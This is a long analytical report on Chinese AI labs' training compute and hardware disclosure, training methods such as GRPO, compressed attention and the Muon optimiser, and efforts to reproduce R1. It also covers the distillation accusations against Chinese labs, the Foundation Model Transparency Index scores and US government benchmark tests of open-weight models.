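The disclosure weakens SemiAnalysis's suspicion that DeepSeek had kept quiet about R1's compute to hide how many chips it had. The official training run used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster DeepSeek had already described in the V3 report, for less than two weeks, so disclosing it earlier would not have revealed any hidden chips. The figure doesn't cover failed attempts, and R1 as a project may have used far more compute.

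### What DeepSeek stopped disclosing with V4

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as V3 and about a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in China's proposed export controls. V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, comes to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than V3. Yet DeepSeek reports that on most of its internal tests, the V4-Flash base model beat the V3.2 base model, which has V3's design. If so, training compute does not reliably indicate quality across models released more than a year apart.

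V4's post-training makes these estimates less complete than the one for V3. DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. A calculation based on the 33 trillion tokens leaves out the compute used to train the specialists.

Readers also can't check GPU-hours for V4 as they can for V3. The V3 report has a section on the company's computing clusters and a table of training costs. The V4 report has no section on clusters, and its account of pre-training names no chip and gives no GPU-hours, although it specifies the learning rate, the batch size and many other settings. DeepSeek still published technical detail, but it had become more secretive about hardware.

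If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro on H800s at the speed it reported for V3, pre-training would have taken about 7.9 million GPU-hours. The 2,048-chip cluster from the V3 report would have needed more than five months, and 10,000 chips about 33 days. A much smaller company than the one Patel and colleagues described could have done either, so V4-Pro's size and token count can't show how many chips DeepSeek owns.

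### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Huawei chips?

Press reports before the release gave different impressions of which chips DeepSeek was using for V4. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips but run into persistent technical problems. It had gone back to Nvidia for training and kept Huawei's chips for inference (running a finished model). In February 2026 Reuters quoted an American official as saying DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules barred it from buying. Meanwhile, DeepSeek's work to make V4 run on Ascend encouraged the idea that V4 was a model for Chinese hardware. These accounts are easier to reconcile if training and inference are considered separately, since a company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another.

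The V4 report suggests that DeepSeek did at least some of the training on Nvidia hardware, but it doesn't show how much, or on which generation of chip. The report refers to "SMs", Nvidia's name for the processing units inside its chips, when explaining how DeepSeek made the backward pass, a step needed only in training, give exactly the same result every time. DeepSeek tested another technique, which lets chips exchange data while they calculate, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, but the speed-ups it reports are for running the model, including the stage of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its attempts. It released only the Nvidia version of that code.

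*SLAI T-Rex*, a July 2026 paper, shows that Huawei's chips can further train an already trained V4 model. It comes from the AI Training Platform Team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, and its byline lists neither Huawei nor DeepSeek. The team took V4-Pro's published weights and updated all 1.6 trillion parameters on a Huawei CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. The training data consisted of text and worked examples from operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. V4-Pro's average score on four tests in this field rose from 70.16 to 77.33 per cent.

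With publicly available training recipes, the team reached only 11.67 per cent of the chips' theoretical peak. In its profile of a training step, communication between chips took up 52 per cent of the measured time. The code for V4's unusual attention mechanism also ran badly on Ascend, because the chips spent most of their time moving data while their calculating units were largely idle. After rewriting much of this code and changing how it divided the model among the chips, the team reached 34.22 per cent, nearly three times the starting figure and similar to V3's 35 per cent on the H800.

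So training a model of this size on Ascend is practical. The 910C's 16-bit peak is roughly 780 trillion operations per second. At 34 per cent of that, pre-training V4-Pro would take around 10 million chip-hours, or a little under four months on ten CloudMatrix systems. China probably had enough chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had supplied Huawei with enough silicon for about a million 910Cs, as well as 800,000 of an older model.

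But *SLAI T-Rex* describes post-training on just 10,000 examples, far less data than the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for pre-training. A short run can also avoid hardware faults that would interrupt one lasting months. The poor starting result is weak evidence that DeepSeek did not pre-train V4 on Ascend, since a company that had done so would already have solved many of these problems, but DeepSeek may have solved them and kept the code private.

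### What Qwen, Kimi and GLM disclose

The other developers also publish sizes and token counts for some models but disclose less about their hardware. The table draws on the developers' own papers, *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Kimi K2* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026), and includes the two DeepSeek models for comparison. The last column applies the 6 × N × D rule to the published figures.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training chip | Pre-training GPU-hours | Compute, FLOP |
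|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37B | 14.8T, disclosed | H800, disclosed | 2.664M, disclosed | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22B | 36T, disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 32B | 15.5T, disclosed | H800, disclosed | Not disclosed | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | 40B | 28.5T, disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B | 33T, disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

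Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 3.0 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2. These estimates closely match the figures calculated from the releases, but they don't independently confirm them, because Epoch starts from the same published sizes and token counts. If a developer misstated its token count, the calculated figure and Epoch's estimate for that model would be wrong by the same proportion.

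Qwen3 has the fewest active parameters in the table but needed more compute than V3, because Alibaba trained it on more than twice as many tokens. Active parameter count alone is a poor basis for estimating compute. Pre-training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 104 billion active parameters, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if Moonshot used as many tokens as for K2, and more than twice that if it used as many as V4-Pro was trained on. Neither estimate includes the extra reinforcement learning that turned K3 into K3.1 Pro.

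Alibaba did publish GPU-hours for one post-training experiment, which compared two ways of further training the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours, while distillation from a larger model took 1,800 and produced better scores. A developer that already has a strong model can evidently use it to make good small ones with little additional compute, but the figures for the small models then omit most of the compute behind their performance, which was used to train the larger model.

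### DeepSeek's total computing power

In July 2026, a figure attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put the company's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in total, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The figure came from minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, which Zhang reported in the Yicai article *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, the company also believed that it trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months but had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power.

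The twentieth refers to DeepSeek alone, not to China's share of the world's computing. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) cites Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering as putting China at 21 per cent of global capacity and the United States at 46 per cent. That gives China nearly half as much as America, but the figures are for computing capacity in general, not specifically for chips suited to training large models. Liang's remark is also ambiguous. He may have been comparing all the computing the companies had or only what they used for particular models, and the two could differ greatly.

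The figure of a twentieth is thinly sourced. Zhang noted that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed that the minutes were authentic. EFE's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* repeated the figure the same day, but credited Yicai and added no confirmation. The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated selected questions and answers from what it called an unofficial recording and warned that the speaker had not confirmed it. These include questions about the computing gap with America but not the remark about a twentieth.

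Some evidence suggests the meeting was real. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* treats the minutes as genuine and mentions reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. But Liang was asking the investors to pay for more chips, so he had good reason to present his company as short of them and unusually efficient.

The 20,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips. If most of the 20,000 arrived in the two months before the meeting, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 when it released V4 in April 2026, more than a year after that estimate. Part of the gap may be due to different definitions, since the larger figure included chips shared with High-Flyer and weaker H20s, several of which might count as one H100. The minutes may also omit hardware that Liang preferred not to discuss. According to ChinaTalk, he told the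 investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips" and so needed Huawei's chips less than its rivals did. A company with smuggled chips would have a reason to leave hardware out of a technical report. ChinaTalk also reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newer Ascend 950 chips, but it is unclear whether the 20,000 includes any of them.

The rule allows a rough test of another of Liang's reported remarks. He said that the largest models now had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the best Chinese ones, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding on computing. The funding was more than $7 billion. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters on V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At V3's training speed and DeepSeek's assumed price of $2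 per GPU-hour, that would take 128 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $260 million.

DeepSeek could easily have afforded it by the accounting that produced the $5.576 million figure. If Liang meant what he reportedly said, he was including much more, such as buying the chips, running experiments, using more data and doing far more reinforcement learning. Access to chips would also be a problem, because all 20,000 would be needed for the one model for almost nine months. His remark, if genuine, supports Amodei and Patel's complaint that the cost of a final training run is a poor guide to what it takes to compete.

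Publishing GPU-hours for V4 would help test the token count, and naming the chips would answer the question about Huawei, but both would cover only the official run, so the disagreement over the fleet would remain. Knowing DeepSeek's total compute would require its purchase and rental records, including any contracts for data centres abroad, and the logs showing which jobs ran on which chips. An inspector could compare these with the data centres' electricity use, which would make it hard to hide a large fleet running experiments around the clock, even if none of them led to a published model.

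Financial accounts can show how much a company spent on computing, but the company need not disclose which chips it used or which models it used them for. Z.ai has had to publish audited accounts since it listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot will have to if it goes ahead with its own listing. DeepSeek has reportedly postponed its plans to list.

Estimates of chip supply can put a ceiling on the compute that all Chinese developers could have used together, but they can't show how many of the chips went to DeepSeek. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia by combining the performance of each company's chips with the number it makes. Adding China's imported and smuggled chips to the same calculation gives the ceiling for the country.

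## Training methods and data, compared with what American developers publish

The Chinese reports reveal far more about training methods than about training data. DeepSeek's V4 report explains a new attention mechanism with equations, settings and working code, but describes the preparation of more than 32 trillion tokens in two paragraphs. Outsiders can implement several of the published methods from the papers alone, but have had more trouble matching the results because these also depend on data and settings that the companies do not publish.

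### Group relative policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning compares the score of a model's answer with an expected score. Before 2024, developers usually trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict that expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average.

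If the model writes G answers and a scoring rule gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If six of the eight had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, because right answers were more common. If all eight had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

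The algorithm then adjusts the model to maximise

J = average over the answers of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD.

Here ρᵢ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function limits this ratio so that no single answer can change the model too much. With ε set to 0.2, a right answer that has become 1.5 times as likely counts as only 1.2 times as likely and contributes 2.08 to the total instead of 2.60. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

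*DeepSeekMath* used the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and raised its score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. DeepSeek then applied it to the much larger V3 to train R1. The rewards for reasoning came mostly from simple rule-based checks, such as whether the final answer was correct or a program passed its tests.

### V4's compressed attention

With a million tokens of context, ordinary attention compares each new token with a million stored entries in every layer, and those entries take a great deal of memory. V4-Pro reduces both the computation and the memory by merging entries, and most of its layers alternate between two ways of merging them.

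In one kind of layer, which DeepSeek calls compressed sparse attention, the model stores one entry for every four tokens, so a million tokens become 250,000 entries. For each new token, a small scoring network called the indexer ranks these entries, and the main attention mechanism reads only the 1,024 highest-ranked. In the other kind, heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry. A million tokens then become about 7,800 entries, few enough for the model to read them all. Both kinds also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby words usually matter most.

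The merging is a weighted average. In a heavily compressed layer, the entry for a block of 128 tokens is

C = s₁⊙c₁ + s₂⊙c₂ + … + s₁₂₈⊙c₁₂₈,

where each c is one token's entry, a list of 512 numbers, and each s is a list of weights that the model calculates from the text. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the lists number by number. At each position in the list the weights add up to one, so one token can dominate some parts of the merged entry while a different token dominates others.

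*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the memory V3.2 uses for these entries and about a quarter of the arithmetic. V4-Flash needs 7 per cent of the memory and 10 per cent of the arithmetic. V3.2 was already efficient, and DeepSeek estimates that the V4 models use about 2 per cent of the memory needed by a common attention design that stores its entries as 16-bit numbers.

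Outsiders can check the design by running the model. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* reports running V4-Flash on two Nvidia chips and finding 41 layers that use more than the most recent tokens. An indexer selects 512 entries in 21 of those layers, and the other 20 use the 128-to-1 compression. This matches DeepSeek's description of a 43-layer model whose first two layers use only the most recent tokens.

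The losses from the compression are harder to establish. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reproduces DeepSeek's results on a test of finding particular items in a long text. V4-Pro's accuracy stayed above 82 per cent up to 256,000 tokens but fell to 59 per cent at a million. Without an uncompressed version of V4 for comparison, nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much of that drop the compression caused.

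### Moonshot's optimiser

During training, the computer calculates a gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the model's error. An optimiser uses the gradient to change the parameters. The standard optimiser, AdamW, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024, works out the change for each matrix of parameters as a whole.

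Recent gradients usually push a matrix strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Mathematicians can write such a matrix as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of each direction. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones. Finding U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial that moves every strength x towards 1. In DeepSeek's version the first eight steps use

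x → 3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵.

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two. This polynomial is fast but overshoots, so DeepSeek uses a gentler one for the last two steps, which brings the strengths very close to 1.

Moonshot adapted Muon to train large language models. In *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), it added weight decay, which stops parameters from growing without limit, and rescaled Muon's updates so that matrices of different shapes learned at similar rates. Moonshot claimed that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same error. While developing Kimi K2, Moonshot found that some attention scores grew dangerously large, so it added a rule called QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights that produce a score whenever that score passes a limit. It reported training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps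 in error.

DeepSeek adopted Muon for most of V4, including Moonshot's weight decay and rescaling. It left out QK-Clip because V4's attention design already limits attention scores. A rival's decision to train a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with Muon is better evidence that it works than Moonshot's own results, although DeepSeek did not publish how much compute it saved. V4 still had jumps in error, which DeepSeek traced to the expert layers, so training with Muon evidently isn't always as smooth as it was for Moonshot.

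Chinese companies also borrow from American publications. The V4 report cites work OpenAI published in 2025 for two techniques. One limits the size of numbers inside the expert layers, and the other lets parts of the attention mechanism give almost no weight to any earlier text.

### The papers before January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's share price fell by 17 per cent, wiping almost $600 billion off its market value. Investors were reacting largely to the idea that DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to build a leading model, but DeepSeek had published most of the methods involved months earlier. It described its system of many small experts in January 2024, GRPO in February, its memory-saving attention in May and, in August, a way to spread work evenly among the experts without distorting the training objective. The V3 report, which included a cost table,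 had been online for a month.

Part of the shock therefore came from people not having read the earlier papers. But even someone who had read them carefully by December 2024 would have learned from R1 that reinforcement learning with such simple rewards could bring a model of that size close to OpenAI's o1, then the leading reasoning model.

### Attempts to rebuild R1

Trying to repeat the work is the best test of a technical report. Many groups tried to reproduce R1 because DeepSeek had outlined the training but withheld the data and many of the settings. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes one of the most complete attempts, Hugging Face's Open-R1. The project planned to recreate first the small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning alone, and finally the whole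 training process.

Other groups successfully recreated the small models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning existing models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on 800,000 examples that it did not release. These groups collected their own problems, had R1 solve them and kept the solutions that passed automatic checks. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares the results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent. A model of the same size from a project called AM, trained on 1.4 million examples, scored 72.7. Light-R1 scored 73.0 with about 79,000 examples, although it started from a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already post-trained.

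These results confirm that smaller models can learn to reason from R1's written reasoning. They provide little evidence about whether another laboratory could have made R1, since the groups needed R1 to write the examples. Some scores are also doubtful. The Light-R1 team found questions from MATH500, a popular test, in several of the open data sets, and Zhang and colleagues found that only two of the projects they reviewed clearly reported removing such overlaps.

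Reproducing the reinforcement learning was harder. In *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied ordinary GRPO to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The trained model scored 30 per cent on AIME, whereas DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent from the same starting model. The researchers suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details. After they made several changes of their own, the model scored 50 per cent with half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

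One change was to discard any problem that the model solved every time or never, because such problems give GRPO no training signal. Another let the probability of unlikely tokens rise faster. Others altered how the algorithm averaged over long answers and how it penalised answers that exceeded the length limit. DeepSeek's published formula worked but was not enough to reproduce its published result, and DeepSeek may have used similar fixes or quite different ones.

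*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified a flaw in the formula. The *DeepSeekMath* version divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This encourages the model to write longer answers when it is wrong. DeepSeek had presented R1-Zero's lengthening answers as a sign that it was learning to think for longer, but some of the growth may have come from the formula. Outsiders could find the flaw only because DeepSeek had published the method.

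The *Nature* version of the R1 paper later supplied some of the missing settings, including that R1-Zero wrote sixteen answers for each question. The 2025 reproductions that Zhang and colleagues compare used models with at most 72 billion parameters, about a ninth of R1's total, so they did not test DeepSeek's results at full size.

### What the developers withhold

The V4 report is typical of what a developer discloses and what it leaves out.

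| Subject | What the V4 report gives | What another laboratory would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources and mixture | Broad categories and total tokens | The sources and the share of each category |
| Filtering | DeepSeek removed mass-produced and templated web pages | The rules, and how much text they removed |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Areas such as mathematics, coding and the use of tools | The problems and the standards for scoring them |
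| Failed experiments | Sudden jumps in error and the remedies | The designs DeepSeek tried and abandoned |
| Training code | Code for running the model and for some operations used in training | The complete training system |

V4 partly grades itself, so the lack of detail about scoring is an important gap in DeepSeek's report. A program can check a maths answer but not the quality of an essay, so for tasks like essay writing DeepSeek wrote rubrics (lists of criteria) and trained V4 to score answers against them. The report says this needed only a small amount of human judgement, but it doesn't publish the rubrics. Outsiders can therefore copy the method without knowing what DeepSeek rewarded.

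The reproductions of R1 show how much the choice of data matters. Open-R1 assembled 220,000 maths problems but got better results from a subset of 94,000, possibly because the rest were easier. Another project, LIMO, chose just 817 examples from tens of millions of problems and still reached 57.1 per cent on AIME. Much of the skill in both projects lay in selecting the examples, which is the step the Chinese reports describe least.

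DeepSeek also gives no way to separate the effects of data and method. It attributes V4-Flash's advantage over the larger V3.2 to better architecture, data and training together. If most of the gain came from data, another laboratory that copied the architecture would get only a small part of it.

Failed experiments are the one area where DeepSeek has sometimes disclosed more than American developers. Its first R1 paper described two approaches that had not worked, including one that scored each reasoning step separately. Such reports can save other laboratories weeks of computing, so a company gives up an advantage by publishing them.

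### Distillation from American models

The most serious dispute about data is whether Chinese developers trained on the outputs of American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this technique, distillation, "a widely used and legitimate training method", and companies routinely use it to train small models from their own large ones. The accusations concern distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of service.

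OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said on television that there was "substantial evidence" but did not present it. In February 2026 OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Reuters, the memo said that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's restrictions and disguised where their requests came from.

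Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It says that DeepSeek's requests targeted reasoning and ways around censorship, while Moonshot's focused on tool use and computer vision. Anthropic reportedly identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and data that pointed to individual researchers.

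Fortune (2026) described the allegation as one of violating corporate law, but the statement it quoted from Anthropic mentions only the company's terms of service and regional access restrictions. Breaking a supplier's terms is not necessarily a crime, which matters to a government deciding how to respond.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be trivial as pre-training data. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than 0.005 per cent of V4-Pro's total. But they could matter a great deal in post-training. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, and LIMO used only 817. Moonshot's alleged total is more than four times DeepSeek's 800,000. The counts don't show how many answers the companies used, or for which models. Some requests may have been ordinary testing, and only Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, has the full logs.

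DeepSeek gave its fullest reply five months before Anthropic's accusation, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper and its correspondence with the reviewers. The company denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It said that V3's pre-training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI models. It said it had not added such material deliberately. Those answers would explain why V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which critics had taken as evidence of copying. DeepSeek also pointed out that V3's data ended in July 2024, before any advanced reasoning model was publicly available.

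For R1 this defence is fairly persuasive. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which would have made copying it difficult, and the reproductions showed that reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning without access to it. Tunstall, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be certain but thought DeepSeek's method was probably good enough not to need OpenAI's examples. The defence does not apply to later models, which DeepSeek trained when several American reasoning models were on sale.

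The technical reports mention synthetic data often and usually name the company's own models as the source. Alibaba used its Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens for Qwen3. Moonshot used an earlier Kimi model and in-house specialist models to write candidate answers for K2. For V3, DeepSeek used one of its older models to answer questions that required little reasoning, and people checked the results. These descriptions may be accurate but incomplete, since the companies do not publish the examples.

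V4 relies heavily on distillation, but of a kind that would not work with Claude as the teacher. DeepSeek used more than ten specialist models as teachers. As the final model writes an answer, one of the specialists computes a probability for each of the roughly 128,000 possible next tokens, and training brings the final model's probabilities closer to the specialist's. Claude's ordinary interface returns text without these probabilities. If outside answers entered V4's post-training, the most likely place was an earlier stage, when DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist on what it calls "high-quality, domain-specific data". DeepSeek doesn't say in the report who or what wrote that data.

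Researchers can't answer this question from the weights either. A model may resemble Claude because its developer copied Claude or because both models were trained on the same web pages. To tell which, an investigator would have to compare the developer's fine-tuning examples with the American companies' logs.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

American developers withhold much of the same information about training data as Chinese developers do, and most also say less about their methods. OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when it declined to give GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute or data in its report on the model. Wan and colleagues' December 2025 transparency index allows a more systematic comparison.

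The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point: 34 cover the resources and methods used to build a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, then sent the results to the companies for comment. Each company's score is for one leading model: R1 for DeepSeek, Qwen3 for Alibaba and o3 for OpenAI.

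Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. DeepSeek's score works out at 32 and Alibaba's at 26, because the two averaged 29 and differed on twelve indicators, nine of them in DeepSeek's favour. One passage in the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but those figures don't match the paper's averages.

The totals obscure very different strengths. The table converts Wan and colleagues' percentages for each topic into points. It covers just over half of the indicators, so the rows don't add up to the totals.

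| Topic and number of indicators | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data (12) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Properties of the data (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute (9) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Information about the model, such as its design (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Risks and the model's safeguards (10) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
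| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Safeguards in products and for customers (5) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All indicators (100) | 32 | 26 | 31 | 35 | 46 | 41 |

The first four topics are the most useful for working out how a company built its model. On these, DeepSeek earned 10 points out of 30 and OpenAI earned 1. On the last three, DeepSeek earned 2 out of 22 and OpenAI earned 17, partly because American system cards report safety evaluations. OpenAI's small overall lead therefore does not show that it reveals more about how it trains its models. Meta's disclosures about how it built its model resembled those of the Chinese companies, which suggests that releasing weights affects these disclosures more than nationality does.

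Even DeepSeek did poorly on data. It earned only one point for the properties of its data, for disclosing the amount, and neither it nor Alibaba described the mix of languages or subjects well enough to earn a point. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from naming their sources. Fuller disclosure is possible, since IBM earned all 34 points for the resources and methods behind its model and was the only one of the thirteen companies to release its training code.

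The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. The drop overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 index raised the standard for several indicators and 55 of the 100 were new. Some companies did publish less than before. The index covers only two of the four main Chinese developers. Z.ai did not respond to the researchers, and they did not contact Moonshot.

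The researchers may have missed some Chinese disclosures, even though one of them read Chinese. They tested an AI search agent alongside their own search. For Alibaba, the agent found more relevant information on 16 indicators and the researchers found more on another 16. The final scores used both sets of findings, but because each search missed so much, both may have overlooked other documents.

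The larger limitation is that the index scores what companies disclose, mostly in documents. Releasing the weights earns one point, the same as publishing terms of use, even though outsiders can use the weights to test much that the developer never wrote about. The index also gives no extra credit for a method that rivals can reproduce. A full explanation of GRPO counts towards a few general indicators, such as whether a company describes its stages of training, but a much vaguer account could earn some of the same points.

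A point also doesn't mean that a statement is true, since a company could earn the point for data size by giving a false token count. DeepSeek received no credit for disclosing the compute used in its final training run. It had published the GPU hours for V3 in December 2024, but the researchers were scoring R1, and DeepSeek didn't publish R1's hours until September 2025, when they were finalising the scores.

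## What testing the weights shows about capability

Publishing a model's weights earns one point out of 100 in Wan and colleagues' transparency index, but the weights are better evidence of capability than anything the developer writes, because outsiders can run them on problems the developer has never seen. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have run such tests since 2025, and most of their results put the best Chinese open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading American models.

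### What a tester can do with the files

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests Chinese models for the American government. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of sending questions to Z.ai's API.

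A company can change the model behind an API at any time. After DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash in September 2026, nobody could repeat an earlier test of V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API. Downloaded weights stay the same, so another laboratory can run the same test on the same model years later. Testers who run the model themselves can also keep their questions secret, because sending them to an API gives the developer a copy.

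A mistake in the setup, however, can make a good model look weak. To rule this out, CAISI first repeated two of Z.ai's own tests to check that it got the same results. Even omitting a prompt that Z.ai recommends lowered GLM-5.2's maths scores by 5 to 10 per cent. Many private testers rent the model from a third-party host instead of running it themselves, and *How far behind are open models* warns that a poorly run copy may exaggerate the Chinese models' lag.

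The files also settle questions about a model's design. Before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training K3 further, has 104 billion, so the estimate was probably about half the true number. Using it in the 6 × N × D rule would have halved the estimate of K3's training compute too.

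Testers can also train the model further to find out how much more it can do, but neither government has published results from doing this with the models discussed here. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made no special effort to improve the models' performance, so it thinks its results are slightly too low. Moonshot turned K3 into the stronger K3.1 Pro largely through more reinforcement learning, so the July 2026 tests of K3 did not show the most it could do with further training. Anyone with enough chips could have tried something similar with K3's weights.

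The weights show a model's parameter count (N in the compute rule) but not the number of tokens it was trained on (D). They contain no list of the training documents and no information about models the company hasn't released.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

CAISI's first evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, scored below the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

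Two months later, CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking and found only a modest improvement over V3.1. Kimi scored 93.1 per cent on problems from a maths competition, compared with GPT-5's 91.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0 per cent to GPT-5's 73.5. In the later tests, too, Chinese models were close to American ones on exam questions but well behind on some multi-step tasks.

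CAISI (2026) next tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on nine benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 (estimated) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
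| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46 | — | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
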